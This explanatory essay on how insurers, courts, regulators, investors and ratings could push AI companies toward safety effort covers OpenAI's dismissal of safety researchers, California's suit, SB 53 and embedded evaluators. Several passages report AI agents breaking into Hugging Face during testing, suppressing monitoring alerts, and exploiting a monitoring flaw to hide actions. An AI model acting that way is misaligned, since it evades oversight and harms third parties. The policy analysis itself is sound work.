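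OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the messaging app, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said the researchers' public letter had left out a "significant breach of trust". The leaders gave no details of the breach, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

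The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal on this subject with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

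Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and most of OpenAI's staff probably can't either, like the new inspector who hears that last year's team got no bonus and doesn't know why. A company with valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who leak them. But if an employee thinks that reporting a flaw would raise his chance of dismissal by two percentage points, and dismissal would cost him $1.5 million in unvested shares, the report costs him $30,000 on average. He would lose the same amount from the delayed release, and he might bear both losses.

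Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. He is a party to the dispute, so his account is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. The fear could be real even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because employees have to act on what they believe the reasons were.

OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside assessors and open discussion of safety. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it, and argues that only steps that require a sacrifice, or are credible for some other reason, would reassure the staff. The researchers asked for one such step, clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

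Companies could also protect evaluators' shares. Under agreements signed in October 2026, Anthropic's top three executives receive an extra 12 months of vesting on their time-based awards if the company dismisses them without cause. With the same protection, evaluators would lose less if they were dismissed over an unwelcome report. This wouldn't have helped the OpenAI researchers, however, unless someone outside management could decide whether the company had cause to dismiss them.

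## Using interim signals to hold AI companies to safety effort

Better pay for safety staff does little if their managers don't want to hear bad news. The incentive may then have to come from outside the company, with the company as the agent and insurers, courts, regulators, investors or the public as possible principals.

| Principal | What it sees before a disaster | What it controls | Can it commit to using what it sees? |
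|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Whatever it makes the company show before granting cover | Premiums, conditions and the cover itself | Yes, by contract, though a competitor may ask fewer questions |
| Court | Incidents that lead to a lawsuit | Damages and orders | Only once somebody sues, and often years later |
| Regulator | Published policies, incident reports and sometimes the model | Fines and orders | Partly, because officials choose which cases to pursue |
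| Investor | Accounts, news and published test results | The price of capital, and some votes | Rarely, except through a loan contract |
| Public | News and ratings | Custom, job applications and political support | No |

### Insurers

An insurer pays for part of any accident, so it has a reason to look for carelessness beforehand. But insurance also gives the company that buys it less reason to be careful. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the insurer's scrutiny outweighs the company's weaker incentive. Trout works for an AI insurer that has an interest in the answer but didn't fund the research.

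Existing insurance policies probably cover most everyday losses from AI, such as those from a chatbot's false statements or copyright infringement. They almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim, so catastrophes are largely uninsured.

Trout thinks catastrophes are also where insurers could do the most good. Studies of pollution insurance suggest the same. Insurance seems to have reduced large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but insured companies sometimes became less careful about small, frequent pollution. An insurer can learn what small accidents cost from the claims it receives, but a single catastrophe could ruin it, so it has to study that risk beforehand.

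Governments could require AI developers to buy insurance. Trout compares a weak version of this rule with a strong one. In the weak version, many companies must carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the rule let them, and wait for claims on the other harms. The largest companies would buy cover from their own subsidiaries, known as captives, which have no reason to challenge the parent company.

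The strong version applies only to the few most advanced developers. Each must carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that it doesn't own. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6–10% of the insured amount each year. Trout expects few or no sellers above $500 million.

The government would therefore have to create the supply. Trout suggests encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did, and threatening to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't. Each member would want the others to be careful, because all of them would share the losses. But AI developers compete fiercely, and a mutual's inspectors might include engineers on loan from rival companies. A developer would be reluctant to show them an unreleased model.

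Premiums alone would provide only a modest incentive. At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. Suppose the insurer waived the whole premium for a company that passed a test with the same pass rates as the chemical plant's test. Careful work would raise the chance of passing by 0.4, so the discount could motivate safety work costing up to $80 million a year. Refusing cover would be a much stronger penalty if the company couldn't legally operate without it. But an insurer that shut down a leading AI company this way would face enormous political pressure to reverse its decision.

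Insurers may also find it too hard to price each company's risk. Trout cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who expect insurers to struggle with this for AI as they have for cyberattacks. Premiums would then depend on crude facts such as a company's size and its customers' industries. That might slow reckless expansion, but it wouldn't reward a company for being careful. Insurers can still require specific precautions, as cyber insurers do when they make customers use a second login check. An AI insurer could require a developer to have its monitors running before any dangerous-capability test.

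A worse problem is that an insurer saves money whenever its customer avoids liability, even if the harm is just as great. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hid damaging information after a breach. Trout favours strict liability partly for this reason. If a developer owes damages however careful it was, neither it nor its insurer gains by hiding evidence of carelessness. Insurers also handle harms that take years to appear badly. Asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure, too late for premiums to influence anyone's behaviour.

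Insurers' record on rare disasters is mixed. Trout finds that they have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, because they knew what they were uncertain about. But terrorism before 2001 and pandemic business closures caught them unprepared. Some AI disasters may also catch them unprepared.

Part of Trout's case has weakened. In 2025, a $20 billion liability, roughly the most commercial insurers could cover, looked likely to bankrupt the smaller AI companies and perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic too. By June 2026, Anthropic held more than five times that amount in cash. The judgment-proof problem remains for a trillion-dollar disaster, but $2 billion of insurance hardly helps with that. The argument for insuring the leading companies now depends more on Trout's other reasons, such as overconfident founders and the race for customers.

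### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

A court can't collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or kills the people who would have sued. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting them earlier. When an AI system causes a small harm that reveals a risk of a far larger one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

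Suppose a careless way of testing models has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Suppose it also causes a small incident about once in 20 years. If courts added $2 billion to the damages for each small incident, the company would expect to pay $100 million a year in added damages. It would then save money by taking any precaution that removed both risks for less than that.

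Weil combines this with strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, who must pay for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions. Courts therefore don't have to judge the company's effort. A later version of the framework, described by Harvard College (2026), also requires developers to carry more insurance as their models become more capable of causing harm.

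The proposal depends on small incidents being much more common than disasters. If the careless testing caused a small incident only once in 1,000 years, the extra damages would have to be $100 billion, and the company might be unable to pay. Weil accepts that the framework wouldn't work well if companies expected near misses to be rare.

Companies could also prevent the small incidents without reducing the larger risk. In the example, blocking the one kind of break-in that leads to lawsuits would save the company $100 million a year, even if a catastrophe remained just as likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answers that damages should depend heavily on how strongly the small harm and the large risk are correlated. The court would have to estimate, for each case, how much precautions against the small harm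 would reduce the large risk.

It would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If experts disagreed over whether that chance was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, the damages in the example could range from $200 million to $20 billion. Informed people disagree even more widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

American law also limits punitive damages. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards more than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. For a small incident that caused $10 million of harm, that suggests a ceiling of about $90 million, far short of $2 billion.

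Even a perfect formula would leave out some of the harm a developer causes. In an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil points out that one laboratory's progress may push others to move faster and take less care. He doesn't think a court should, or could, hold the first laboratory responsible for what the others do.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly by making developers bear the risks they impose on others, without requiring officials to know which precautions are best. That is an advantage when the technology changes every few months. But courts are slow, and the company may have replaced the model, the test and the managers by the time a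 judgment arrives.

### California's case against OpenAI

In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California is asking a court to act on a near miss, but not to award Weil's kind of damages. Attorney general Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance and violated the state's unfair competition law. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

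*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the suit also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on what counts as a violation, and the range is wide enough that a company would find it hard to plan around. Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If a court treated each incident as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If it counted a million misled customers separately, OpenAI would owe $2.5 billion.

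OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI's conduct was unlawful. Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies will notice that a disclosure became evidence in a lawsuit, and a company whose agents never leave its own network may decide not to disclose such problems.

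The suit could also have the opposite effect, because it accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety. If courts punish false assurances heavily enough, honest disclosure becomes relatively safer. Regulators can strengthen this incentive by being more lenient with people who come forward. US aviation authorities, for example, generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation that didn't cause an accident.

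### What regulators can check and punish

According to a passage that METR quotes, the safety framework required by California's Senate Bill 53 must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses those thresholds, so the state can check whether the company followed its own rules but has little say in how demanding they are.

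The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires companies to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It defines these mostly as events that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Companies therefore might not have to report many of the most informative near misses, such as a break-in that injured nobody, like the one at Hugging Face.

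The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws in force or due to take effect, and compares all three laws' provisions with the practices it grades.

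The European Union has stronger powers to investigate and penalize developers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

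Suppose a company has a turnover of $40 billion, and neglecting a safety duty raises its chance of a fine by 40 percentage points. California's $1 million penalty would then motivate safety work that costs up to $400,000. The EU's maximum fine for this company, $1.2 billion, would motivate work that costs up to $480 million. Few safety programmes at a leading company cost only $400,000, so in California the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow a violation may matter more than the fine.

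Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't yet reached. This gives inspectors a standard to compare test results with. Under Article 92, experts appointed by the Commission can run the tests themselves instead of trusting the company's report. It is much less certain that the Commission would withdraw a popular American model from the European market.

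California and Delaware have another source of leverage over OpenAI because they allowed it to restructure in return for 20 concessions, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, benefiting all of humanity, when they make decisions about safety and security. This seemingly demanding promise would be hard to enforce because a court would struggle to establish what the directors had in mind when they approved a release. A promise that directors will read an outside evaluator's report and then hold a recorded vote would be easier to enforce.

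### Evaluators inside OpenAI

An outside evaluator can give others usable evidence about things that only the company can see. In a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A reported figure for monitoring coverage would not have revealed this flaw.

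OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected its live safeguards, but they hadn't checked. An insurer reading the summary would know that the system had serious flaws in July, but not how many remained in October.

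On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work as embedded assessors. Their access can include unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. The terms vary a good deal, as thezvi sets out.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Length of first stage | Limits on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
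| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed, and must confirm some of what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Not stated | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
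| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo will publish two reports, under more open terms than those of the summer trial. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

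Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers could take a refusal as a sign that OpenAI is hiding something bad, but it might instead be protecting a trade secret, and outsiders can't tell which.

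Critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

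This restriction matters because employees can point an evaluator to problems that don't appear in the agreed documents. An evaluator who could speak only to approved staff might never have met the OpenAI team that saw agents using the message board in May. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

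Thezvi welcomes the voluntary agreements but says the access they give is nothing like an employee's. He also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which would be the most useful check for a regulator enforcing SB 53. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, says he watched outside auditors bargain over small improvements in access despite Altman's promise.

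### Who pays the evaluator, and who can end the work

OpenAI chose all four evaluators, agreed the scope of their work with them, and decides whether to invite them back. The reported terms include no penalty for a bad finding, so its effect depends on whether an insurer, regulator or customer acts on the report.

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay outside testers, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Goodfire may have more to gain than most, since OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information. Goodfire reportedly said no, which suggests that it values its independence.

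An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. In a trial that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, auditors were instead assigned to factories at random and paid from a central fund, while other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. AI evaluators, like pollution auditors, want to be hired again, though an AI model's intentions are harder to judge than smoke is to measure.

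No such fund supports AI evaluators. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, though each company would still have chosen and paid its own auditor. The final law only requires them to describe how they use third parties.

The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor after a harsh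 report would risk embarrassment and perhaps a dispute with the White House.

A principal with money at stake could make the evaluator more independent. An insurer, for example, might pay for the evaluation, choose the evaluator, and cancel the company's insurance if the company ended the evaluation early. The company would then lose more by dismissing a critical evaluator than by accepting the criticism.

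### Investors and public ratings

Investors can make capital more expensive for a careless company, but they also gain when it grows quickly, and they can lose no more than they invested. A lender could go further and write a safety test into a loan, as some banks already do with environmental targets. If a pass from an evaluator cut the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by a quarter of a percentage point, the company would save $25 million a year. At the plant's pass rates, that saving would motivate safety work costing up to $10 million, which is useful but small.

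The public has no contract with the company and relies largely on news and ratings. In its July 2026 ratings, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and weighted the indicators as they saw fit, although not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

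Because every area counts equally, a company gains as much from raising its grade for information sharing as from the same improvement in existential safety. Information sharing is usually easier to improve. Its ten indicators include answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a statement against building superintelligence before there is scientific agreement that it is safe. The experts are free to choose weights, which makes it harder for a company to target particular indicators but also leaves it unsure which improvement would raise its grade.

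The index depends mainly on what companies disclose, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the public knew about the warning signs at OpenAI in late May. OpenAI received the top score for risk assessment in an edition published the same month its agents broke into Hugging Face during a risk assessment. The reviewers may have graded the published evidence fairly, in which case the problem was the evidence available to them.

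The institute does not pay companies for good grades. A good grade could help a company recruit researchers, reassure customers or argue against stricter laws, but nobody has measured these benefits. The grades discourage secrecy somewhat, since a company that shares nothing scores badly. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey, though reviewers also found large gaps in its safety testing.

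### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to stop developing a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. METR's December 2025 review found similar conditions in the policies of eight of the twelve companies it covered. Anthropic enforced its own pledge, so the company could also withdraw it.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that, under its new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Instead, it promised regular risk reports and a published plan for safety work.

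The argument has some force, because a pause by one company prevents the risk from its own models but not from its rivals', and the rivals may gain its customers and staff. However, the change weakens the pledge in a close race, when nobody has a significant lead and companies are most tempted to cut corners. Outsiders also can't easily verify the size of a lead, since companies keep their best models private, so Anthropic would largely judge for itself whether the condition applied.

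Such a pledge is hard to sustain, as the condition for a credible bonus shows. Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion, and the company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. It will keep the pledge only if the trust it would otherwise lose is worth at least $1.1 billion a year. As the company grows, a pause becomes more expensive, but the value of being trusted on this one point may not grow with it.

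Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost much. Its overall grade in the next edition of the safety index was still a C+, although the reviewers had seen the new policy and the institute urged the company to restore the pledge. It later raised a record sum when it listed its shares. It might have scored higher or raised more with the old policy, but neither result suggests that the public or investors punished it severely. The index also reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, so a customer who wanted to punish Anthropic would have had few better alternatives.

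Anthropic did at least announce the change openly, and before a situation arose in which the old pledge would have forced it to stop. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days, but it doesn't limit how far the developer may weaken its promises. Requiring six months' notice before a weaker version takes effect would give insurers, customers and regulators time to respond, and it would stop a company from dropping a pledge in the week when a test result made the pledge hard to keep.
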